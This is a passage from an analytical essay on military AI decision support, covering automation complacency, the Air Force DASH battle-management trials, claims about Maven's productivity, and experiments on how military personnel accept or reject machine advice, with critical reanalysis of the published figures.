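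A lost skill is a cost only if somebody needs it. NASA slides on automation describe the general pattern, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the machine works and greater problems when it fails. A second illustration, again with invented numbers, puts the two together. A staff succeeds at 95 percent of its tasks with a machine. Without the machine, a practised staff succeeds at 85 percent and an unpractised one at 60 percent. If the machine is unavailable for a share *u* of the time, a staff that has come to depend on it succeeds at this share of its tasks:

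0.95(1 − *u*) + 0.60*u*

A staff that always works by hand succeeds 85 percent of the time. Offloading gives a higher average success rate if *u* is below 0.10/0.35, or about 29 percent.

If offloading helps as long as the system is down less than 29 percent of the time, it looks like an easy choice, because few armed forces would buy a system that was down that often. But the limit is lower when outages do the most harm, and an enemy who can jam a network will try to do so at those times. If a failure without the machine does five times as much harm as a failure with it, the limit falls to about 7 percent.

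The staff could also use the machine on most days and practise without it on the rest. Suppose that working by hand one day in ten is enough to stay practised. The staff then averages 94 percent when the machine is available and 85 percent when it isn't, which is better overall than complete dependence if the machine is unavailable more than about 4 percent of the time. The 29 percent figure makes offloading look better than it is because it assumes that the only alternative is never to use the machine.

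### The case that offloading frees attention

The opposing theory, that offloading routine work frees people for harder thinking, is older than Bainbridge's. In 1960 the American computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work that would "prepare the way for insights and decisions", as Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. Lindauer (2026), in *To Offload or Not to Offload*, bases a modern version on the limits of working memory. In this version, draining tasks of little value take up part of that memory, so handing them to AI leaves a person more attention for complex ones. Lindauer applies this to defence, medicine and teaching.

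Supporters of this view can fairly object that critics tend to compare a supervisor who relies on software with an alert person who does the whole job by hand. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited applies equally to an analyst who searches drone video by eye through a long shift, because very little happens in video of a sleeping town. A fair test must also count what tired people miss when they work without software.

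The attention account partly supports their case. If complacency comes from competing tasks, software that does some of those tasks should reduce it. An analyst who no longer writes the night's report has more time to watch the video. Bainbridge herself described simulator research that fits this idea. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they were free to think about it. They reported planning less when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft and the autopilot was coping with them. In another study, an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, but people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. She took this to mean that help from a machine is best used when workload is high.

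Some old skills also stop mattering, such as an analyst's speed at typing sightings into a spreadsheet. If a machine is very accurate and almost always available, the same may become true of skills that now seem essential. In the second illustration, a staff whose machine is down 1 percent of the time still succeeds at nearly 95 percent of its tasks, no matter how much its own skills have declined.

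The argument's weakest step is its assumption that people use freed attention for judgement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who decides how much effort to give each project. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises total output, because the worker can safely put less effort into each project and complete more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, effort falls too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If the worker underrates the AI, output still rises, but more slowly. Both theories can therefore be right, depending on whether people judge the AI's ability correctly.

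Even the favourable result is only partly reassuring for an armed force. The worker in the model uses the spare effort to do more projects rather than to think harder about each one, and correctly identifying ten more targets doesn't make up for striking the wrong building. Real users may not use the spare effort for work at all. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked on the task.

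It can also be hard to tell which work is a burden. Lindauer defines cognitive burden as the load from distractions that are not directly relevant to the task. Retyping sightings into a spreadsheet fits that definition well. Searching the video is also tedious, but it may be how an analyst learns what a normal evening in that town looks like, which she needs to know to judge whether a label is wrong.

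### What would have to be observed

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) tracks a person's reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge over time. Each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken the links between them. In one version, *n* is how strongly AI wears down reasoning, and *p* is how strongly it improves the way reasoning builds knowledge. If *p* is smaller than *n*, reasoning and knowledge both decline. If *p* is more than about 1.9 times *n*, both improve. In between, knowledge grows while reasoning shrinks. Jolakoski and colleagues varied *n* and *p* instead of estimating them from data, and know of no multi-year record that would allow such an estimate. The model therefore doesn't predict which outcome to expect, but it shows that good performance today is compatible with later decline.

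Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measurements that could help. They would test the same people at intervals without the AI, and check whether person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone. The theories above suggest several more specific tests.

| Test | Result if offloading weakens supervision | Result if offloading frees attention |
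|---|---|---|
| Plant the same errors in the output of more and less reliable software | People catch fewer with the more reliable software | People catch about as many with both |
| Give the routine work to software and keep the number of decisions the same | Judgement stays the same or gets worse | Judgement improves |
| Switch the software off without warning once a year | Unaided results fall from year to year | Unaided results hold steady on the tasks that still matter |
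| Compare supervisors who learned the work by hand with those who learned it with software | Those who learned with software supervise worse | Both groups supervise equally well |

The planted errors must be the same in every condition. Otherwise, better software leaves mistakes that are harder to catch, and an attentive reviewer who misses them looks complacent. The number of decisions should also stay the same, because if a headquarters uses the time it saves to approve twice as many targets, the results won't show whether relief from tedium improves judgement.

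Software might free today's officers to think better while their successors never learn the work. For the first several years, the armed force would see only the improvement.

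## What military trials show about speed and quality

The US Air Force has published unusually detailed figures on what AI adds to military planning. Since April 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. The Air Force has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, and each 2025 sprint focused on one function.

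Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, while the software teams watch. The teams then spend two weeks writing their own tools and testing them in similar scenarios, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. This order slightly favours the software, because by the final run the operators have had two weeks' practice at that kind of problem. Repeating the unaided run at the end would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

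### The three sprints of 2025

DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with an early step in planning, working out which actions, such as attacking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that crews using the tools made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

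Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the experiment, said the software's errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the software produced about three times as many valid solutions as the humans did, and about three times as many invalid ones.

Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2, a July 2025 trial in which the task was to choose the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. According to the official results in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, about as accurately as people did, and two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

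The 6,000 solutions work out to about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. It isn't clear which tool this was. If 70 percent of the 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. Users could tolerate that if the software ranked its solutions well, since they would only need to read the top few. The official results don't include how often those top few are valid, which would be a more useful figure.

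Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the sprints, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

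Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. A person would consider the weather without being prompted. A reviewer who assumes the software has done the same could easily approve the infrared weapon, because the rest of the plan looks right.

The DASH 3 trial in September 2025 required complete courses of action, which had to match a bomber to a target and include support such as refuelling, jamming and protection from air defences. Seven teams built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software needed less than a minute, and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans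 met that standard.

### Why the software won by so much in DASH 3

In the first two sprints, the software was faster than people and about as accurate. In the third, it was twice as accurate as people, partly because of how the Air Force made the comparison.

The 97 percent is the best system's score, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance. The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. If all seven tools produced viable plans 85 percent of the time, and assessors graded 30 plans from each, the top scorer would average about 93 percent. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but 97 percent probably overestimates how well even the best tool would do next time. The other tools' scores and the best human crew's score would help, but the Air Force's account includes neither.

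The winning company had also done a lot of work to prepare the data. People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute for generating plans doesn't include this preparation. A headquarters at war would have to keep preparing data as new reports arrived, some of them late or wrong.

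The human score was low partly because the organisers wanted a hard test. Ohlund said the organisers had taken operators "outside of their comfort zone" with problems that spanned several kinds of warfare. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, under deliberate time pressure. These conditions were partly fair to people, because war also brings unfamiliar problems and stress. The software was new to the scenario too, but it had the advantage of retaining everything in the briefing.

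Weather was again mostly missing. The simulation couldn't fully model it, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 therefore gives little evidence on whether the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

"Viable and tactically valid" is also a fairly low standard. Richards and Arrington, who cite the result in their case for smaller headquarters, say the phrase essentially means that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can meet that standard and still be a poor choice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point.

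An airman who doesn't know how a jammer works will struggle to write a good plan that uses one, or to notice when the software has used one wrongly. The software's advantage may therefore be largest on the problems where people are least able to check its work. But judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, so operators who wrote viable plans only 48 percent of the time might still be decent reviewers. The trial could have tested this by asking them to pick out the plans that wouldn't work.

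### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in one experiment, called MASH. Tools from different companies handled successive steps, from possible actions to choice of weapon to a full plan, each passing its results to the next, and members of the Space Force joined the crews. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier but finished five or six in the same time with the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was ongoing but that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

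Sochia's estimate is only one officer's impression, but it is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1. Both describe how fast a crew worked with the software. Breaking Defense calculated a gain of about 400-fold in DASH 2, but that figure compares how fast software and people produced plans and leaves out the time people need to read the software's plans and choose one. If an operator takes two minutes to check each plan, checking three takes her six minutes, which makes her less than three times as fast as the staff who wrote three by hand in 16 minutes. Checking all ten takes her 20 minutes, longer than the staff took. Once software can write a plan in seconds, making it faster saves almost no time, and the easiest way to speed up the team is to check less.

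Chaining tools also lets errors build up. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody catches, the final plan is right only 73 percent of the time. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing an executable plan. If each step were 97 percent reliable, the plan would be sound about two times in three under the same assumptions. Having people check the work between steps would improve that rate but slow the process.

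In July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew in another sprint. The task was to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The organisers compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software, and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's article of the same title quotes the Air Force laboratory's lead scientist as saying that a well-designed team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources", but includes no figures for speed, accuracy or workload. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but it will be harder to measure what share of the answers is valid.

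### Team errors, checking and work without the software

The published accuracy results cover the software's answers, not the decisions crews made after seeing them. Yet the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people with and without the software on quality as well as speed and quantity. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing also collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. The wing may well know whether crews made fewer mistakes with the software, but the official account says only that the findings confirmed AI's ability to speed up decisions while keeping people "at the center of the process".

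None of the published accounts includes the number of software errors that operators caught. The infrared weapon could have been a natural test if somebody had recorded which crews rejected it. In MASH, the operators' job included testing the software's reasoning and reporting faults to developers sitting directly behind them, so they probably found more faults than a tired crew would weeks into a war. To learn what ordinary users catch, researchers have to give them wrong advice on purpose, as they have in other experiments with military personnel.

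No reported run had crews work without the software after they had got used to it. The unaided baseline came first, so it can't show how well they would have coped with losing the software later. A failure halfway through a scenario would at least have tested whether they were still following the situation themselves, though a two-week experiment is too short to measure skill decay.

Operators reported trusting the software more as DASH 3 went on. Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said the 80 percent solutions had increased her trust. That is a good sign if she trusted the better tools more than the worse ones and kept looking for the missing 20 percent. If her trust simply rose with use, it is an early stage of automation complacency. Distinguishing the two requires comparing trust with how often the software was right.

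Most of the evidence comes from the organisation that wants the project to succeed. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and the team that leads the sprints also developed the model of decision-making that the sprints are meant to validate. The officers involved have been fairly open about the limits. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, now the host squadron's commander, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his staff go in "expecting to unlock new things". The sprints are a good way to find out what software to build, but they weren't designed to show how reliably people supervise it.

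### The claim that 20 people matched 2,000

An earlier and more widely repeated result comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed its use of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had "more than two thousand staff members." Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise, but the brief doesn't cite a source for the 2003 staff figure or specify which measure of performance the corps matched.

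Records from 2003 suggest that the comparison is not like for like. In *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war, Orban describes the targeting cell as a "25-person team". The cell worked inside an air operations centre that had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The figure of 2,000 therefore looks like the whole centre's staff, who also planned tanker flights, managed airspace and ran the rest of an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties.

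The corps used 20 people, five fewer than the 25 in the cell alone. This difference probably understates the benefit, because the cell relied on intelligence from others in the centre, and 25 may have been the number on duty rather than the total. But the corps also relied on others, including whoever ran the satellites and maintained the software. A fair comparison would count everyone who contributed to the same number of targets in both cases.

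The claim has spread without new evidence. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's brief, repeated the comparison in 2026 and cited only that brief. CSIS called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Palantir's chief architect for Maven describes the 2,000 staff as "intelligence officers". Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, has claimed a smaller saving on a different task. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a report in The Economist, he said that Maven let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with one-tenth of the manpower, compared with one-hundredth in the better-known claim.

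Maven has improved since those exercises, and officials now cite its wartime record. Stanley told Congress that it had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in the campaign against Iran. He also said the question was no longer whether it worked, but his written statement gives no error rates.

The Army wants to far exceed the pace of targeting in the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days of that war, the Air Force counted 156 missions against urgent targets and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important ones, or about 28 a day. According to Probasco's brief, Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

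## Experiments with military personnel on accepting machine advice

How well an officer uses her 72 seconds depends on what she does when the software is wrong, which the Air Force's published results don't cover. Kahn and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving American cadets some wrong advice, and a team in Canberra did the same with Australian officer trainees. Israeli and French researchers have instead tested whether military personnel prefer to get information from a person or a machine.

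None of the four studies found the strong deference to machines that many legal scholars expect. But all of them used brief simulations, and in the two that planted errors, the machine was wrong about half the time. Militaries would not field software that unreliable, so the results are better evidence of how people treat an unreliable adviser than of how they treat a reliable one.

### Friend or enemy at West Point

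In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 of them completed the experiment for a little course credit, in a median of 12 minutes. The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from the earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task in 2022.

That larger study found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI, so if they followed this pattern, they should have been better calibrated.

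Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds, then ten timed ones with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. Participants gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

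Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but about as averse to the AI's advice. They had predicted that cadets would be less averse, and had set out rival predictions that cadets would show more or less automation bias than civilians.

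### What the percentages are shares of

The 3.9 percent is 20 errors in 516 trials, and the 9.0 percent is 143 errors in 1,592. Kahn and colleagues counted only the five easier rounds, because a hidden feature in the harder ones made it impossible to verify the advice. Five rounds for each of 236 cadets, with an AI advising in about 44 percent of them, makes roughly 519 trials, so the published total of 516 must include the trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. If the AI was wrong in about half of the trials, the error rates where an error was possible were about 8 and 18 percent.

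A regression gives almost the same result. It covers only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background in and attitudes to AI. It estimates that cadets accepted the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are better to quote than 3.9 and 9.0.

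The 45 percent figure has a worse problem. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, the 229 "rejections" mean that cadets turned down correct advice 89 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who could mostly identify the aircraft by themselves. Kahn and colleagues probably counted cadets as following the advice only when they switched to it. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the AI.

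Most of the 45 percent is probably agreement, and the real rate of aversion could differ considerably between the groups. If first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice about half the time, and civilians only about a fifth of the time. This estimate is crude, since a small change in the assumed accuracy changes both numbers, but it casts doubt on the finding that cadets were as averse as civilians.

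### Training, skill or a different sample

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a supposedly well-tested system, so the civilians' apparent automation bias may partly be a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

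The regression counts against this explanation, because practice scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. But a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, and adjusting for it probably removes only part of the difference.

The cadets were also all at one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. More of the cadets were men (72 percent against 43), and more studied science or engineering. The cadets took the test three years later, by which time many more people had seen a chatbot make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't matter much because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of recognising the aircraft, but participants also had to decide whether to believe the AI. Testing cadets at the start and end of their AI teaching would separate the effect of the teaching from that of selection.

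Across all rounds, cadets switched their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent of the time) as for an AI (6.5 percent), and the difference was also small for civilians. Much of the error rate may therefore reflect how readily people take advice from anyone, rather than "automation bias" specifically.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in service it would be, provided that the testing was real. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so cadets gained nothing by paying attention to it.

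### Labels that trainees ignored

The Australian experiment put people closer to the decision to kill. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon covering a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appears and takes out a weapon, a camera or a phone. Trainees were to shoot, by clicking a mouse, only if they positively identified hostile intent. A third of the clips had no labels. The rest had boxes and labels imitating those of a commercial vision system, and half of these were wrong.

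The labels made no significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller account by the same team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), reports that the first 54 trainees watched clear video. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they blurred and darkened the clips for another 27 people, and again found no effect. With clear video, trainees decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with right labels, 78.2 percent with none and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The second group, with blurred video, did best with the wrong labels, at 72.2 percent, which is more likely to be noise than a benefit of bad advice.

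The 27 participants watched 12 clips each and made 324 decisions in total, or about 108 for each kind of label. With a sample this small, a true difference of ten percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. Labels would be most useful when the video is blurred, but that condition had the fewest participants. The study is good evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

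Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on their own eyes because they were confident in what they saw. Large majorities felt they had decided correctly even when they hadn't, and confidence was higher with blurred video than with clear. But they often misjudged what they saw. In the researchers' model of the clear clips, the chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when the stranger held a rifle and 32 percent when he held an unusually shaped camera. With blurred video, the chances were 87 percent for the rifle and 20 percent for the camera.

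Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that with clear video, 96 percent of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire, and 69 percent when it was to shoot. This account is inconsistent with the camera result and with a design in which half the clips called for each choice. The figures would be consistent if 96 percent were the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 69 percent the share of decisions to shoot that were correct. On that reading, trainees fired at nearly two in five of the unarmed people, even in clear video.

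Accurate labels could therefore have helped the trainees considerably. But these labels were right only half the time, which made them no more useful than a coin toss for choosing between two answers. The trainees were about right to ignore them, though they overestimated themselves. The researchers had warned them beforehand that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake.

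### A person or a machine as the source

An officer who approves a strike usually relies on a file assembled by a person or a machine rather than seeing the target directly. Part of judging that file is deciding how far to trust its source. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments on this decision with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer in Haifa, ran the study with the political scientist Michael Gross and the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler.

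The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and the difficulty of holding it accountable. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. He gives no figure for its size and calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

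According to a reader's comment below the abstract on Schneier on Security, participants in the second experiment saw three items of source data behind a recommendation. The reader also reports that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If this is right, the outcome depended on who was deciding as well as on where the intelligence came from.

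Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting. The comparison can show that people didn't favour AI-generated intelligence over intelligence from human analysts, but not that they scrutinised either one properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the proposed strikes deserved approval, and officers approved 80 percent of those from human analysts and 70 percent of those from the AI. They would look averse to the AI while approving far too many of its proposals. To test how well officers scrutinise proposals, the researchers would have to include some that were plainly wrong and count how many of them the officers approved.

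Even real aversion may do little to limit the number of strikes. In the same essay, Shereshevsky describes an argument he makes with the legal scholar Yuval Shany that armed forces have often held back from attacking lawful targets partly because they couldn't find and attack them all. In his example, a human process finds 100 targets a year and an AI system produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80 percent of the human list and only 40 percent of the AI's, strikes would still rise from 80 to 7,300 a year.

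### The same choice in five seconds

*Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, a study by French researchers (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), gave participants a starker choice between human and machine. In a simulated mission, an aircraft was attacking a ground target close to friendly troops, and the soldier guiding it from the ground disagreed with an autonomous AI drone about where the target was. Each supplied a satellite image with a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and participants had five seconds to click on one. The participants were 37 student pilots and 37 experienced pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, and each made 64 choices.

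Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, experienced aircrew to favour the AI, partly because people in an earlier experiment at an air base had turned to an automated aid more as the risk rose. Instead, when the AI and the soldier had the same stated reliability, the experienced group chose the soldier 71 percent of the time. The students chose the soldier 60 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. The difference between the two groups was not significant either.

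Preferring the human when both sources had the same stated reliability isn't an error, because both images matched the description of the target and there was no right answer. The trials with unequal reliability are more informative.

| More reliable source | Students chose the less reliable one | Experienced aircrew chose the less reliable one |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 24% | 11% |
| AI drone | 37% | 28% |

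Every choice in this table was a mistake if participants believed the reliability figures on the screen. Both groups made this mistake more often when the AI was the better source, as one would expect from algorithm aversion. The experienced aircrew favoured the human more when the two sources were tied, yet they also followed the stated reliability more closely overall. A pilot can evidently prefer human advice and still make good use of evidence about reliability.

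The experienced group's preference may also reflect familiarity. They had flown this kind of mission and worked with such soldiers, so they knew what a soldier could do if a question came up. They knew the AI drone only from a brief description in the instructions. Their preference might weaken after a year of flying with a good drone, or strengthen after a single mission in which the drone performed badly.

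### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys reach more senior people than most experiments do, but they measure only opinions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, and who regulated the system. This design shows how much each feature changes the rating when the others vary too.

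Greater precision raised officers' trust in AI, from an average of 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the lowest of these averages is above the midpoint, so the officers were not generally hostile to AI. They trusted it more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and preferred systems that kept some human control. International regulation also raised their trust.

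Lushenko argues that his findings contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The findings do show that officers can describe a trustworthy system. But an officer who sincerely says that trust should depend on precision may still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a long day, because noticing the error takes attention, and a questionnaire doesn't test that. If officers trust the most precise systems most, they may also be least likely to check those systems for errors.

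### Why the results differ

These studies appear to disagree about whether soldiers trust AI too much or too little, but they asked people to do quite different things.

| Study | What people decided | How they could check | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Whether to keep or change their own answer | Compare the aircraft with a guide | Cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer |
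| Dobos and colleagues | Whether to shoot | Watch the video | Decided much the same with or without labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | Examine supporting information, in one experiment | Trusted human intelligence more, until they had more detail |
| Marchand and colleagues | Which of two sources to believe | None, beyond the stated reliability | Leaned towards the human |

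People largely relied on what they saw when they could see the object themselves, but when they had to rely on a report, they preferred one from a person. The Israeli result connects these findings, since the preference for human intelligence disappeared once participants had more information. Explanations can also mislead, and how well they work as a remedy is a separate question. An analyst using Maven faces both situations at once, because she can look at the picture inside the yellow box but can't re-examine every intercepted signal behind a ranked list of targets.

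The timing of the AI's answer also matters. Cadets at West Point committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and people tend to stand by what they have just said. In Maven, the box is already on the image when the analyst opens it, so she has no first answer to defend and may never form one. The cadets' 8 percent is therefore probably too low an estimate for software that gives its answer first.

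High stakes made Israeli personnel warier of AI, and American officers trusted it less for strikes than for intelligence. In both cases distrusting the machine was also the cautious choice, because an officer who doubts it can decline to attack, usually without anyone dying immediately. But an air-defence crew that disbelieves a warning of an incoming missile could be killed, so high stakes might make the crew more likely to trust the machine. None of these four experiments tested such a decision.

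Warnings probably also made people more sceptical. The Australian trainees knew from the briefing that labels could be wrong, and then saw errors for themselves. Some cadets read that their adviser was still in testing, and the French aircrew saw a reliability figure for every choice. By contrast, officers in a headquarters are more likely to have heard how well their system performed in the last campaign.

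Time pressure didn't make participants favour the machine. The French participants had the least time and still leaned towards the human, but clicking on the soldier's image took no longer than clicking on the drone's. Time pressure should favour software when accepting its answer is quicker than working one out, as it is for an officer with a queue of targets to approve. The Australian trainees could have saved effort by reading the labels, but they looked for themselves because they had time. Several complained that 20 seconds was too long.

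### Short sessions and rare errors

These sessions were too short for much automation complacency to develop. The West Point experiment gave each person ten main trials and no competing task. The French aircrew made their 64 choices in less than five and a half minutes of total decision time. The Australian trainees' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that nobody had time to get tired. Laboratory studies in which people monitor a machine for longer are better suited to this problem.

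A short session can hardly test how people respond to a reliable machine, because the machine makes too few errors to study. If each of the 236 cadets had received ten recommendations that were 99 percent accurate, the whole group would have seen about 24 wrong ones, and most cadets would have seen none. Researchers therefore plant many errors, which changes the behaviour they want to measure, because trainees who see a wrong label in the first few clips stop trusting the rest. An analyst whose software is 99 percent accurate has about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 labels, and she may have stopped looking for them by then.

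Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend setting the software's accuracy at 80 percent in future trials, which would make the labels worth using and allow a better test of calibrated reliance. When labels are right only half the time, ignoring them all works as well as any other policy, so the experiment can't distinguish trainees who reject the labels out of good judgment from those who reject them out of stubbornness.

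None of these experiments measured how often military personnel make omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. At West Point, the AI either gave advice or the trial ended after the first answer, so these errors could not occur. The Australian clips without labels didn't test for them either, because the software seemed to be switched off. A test would need software that correctly labels a lorry and two people but leaves out the man with the mortar. Omission errors are the most worrying kind for analysts who now respond to alerts instead of searching video.

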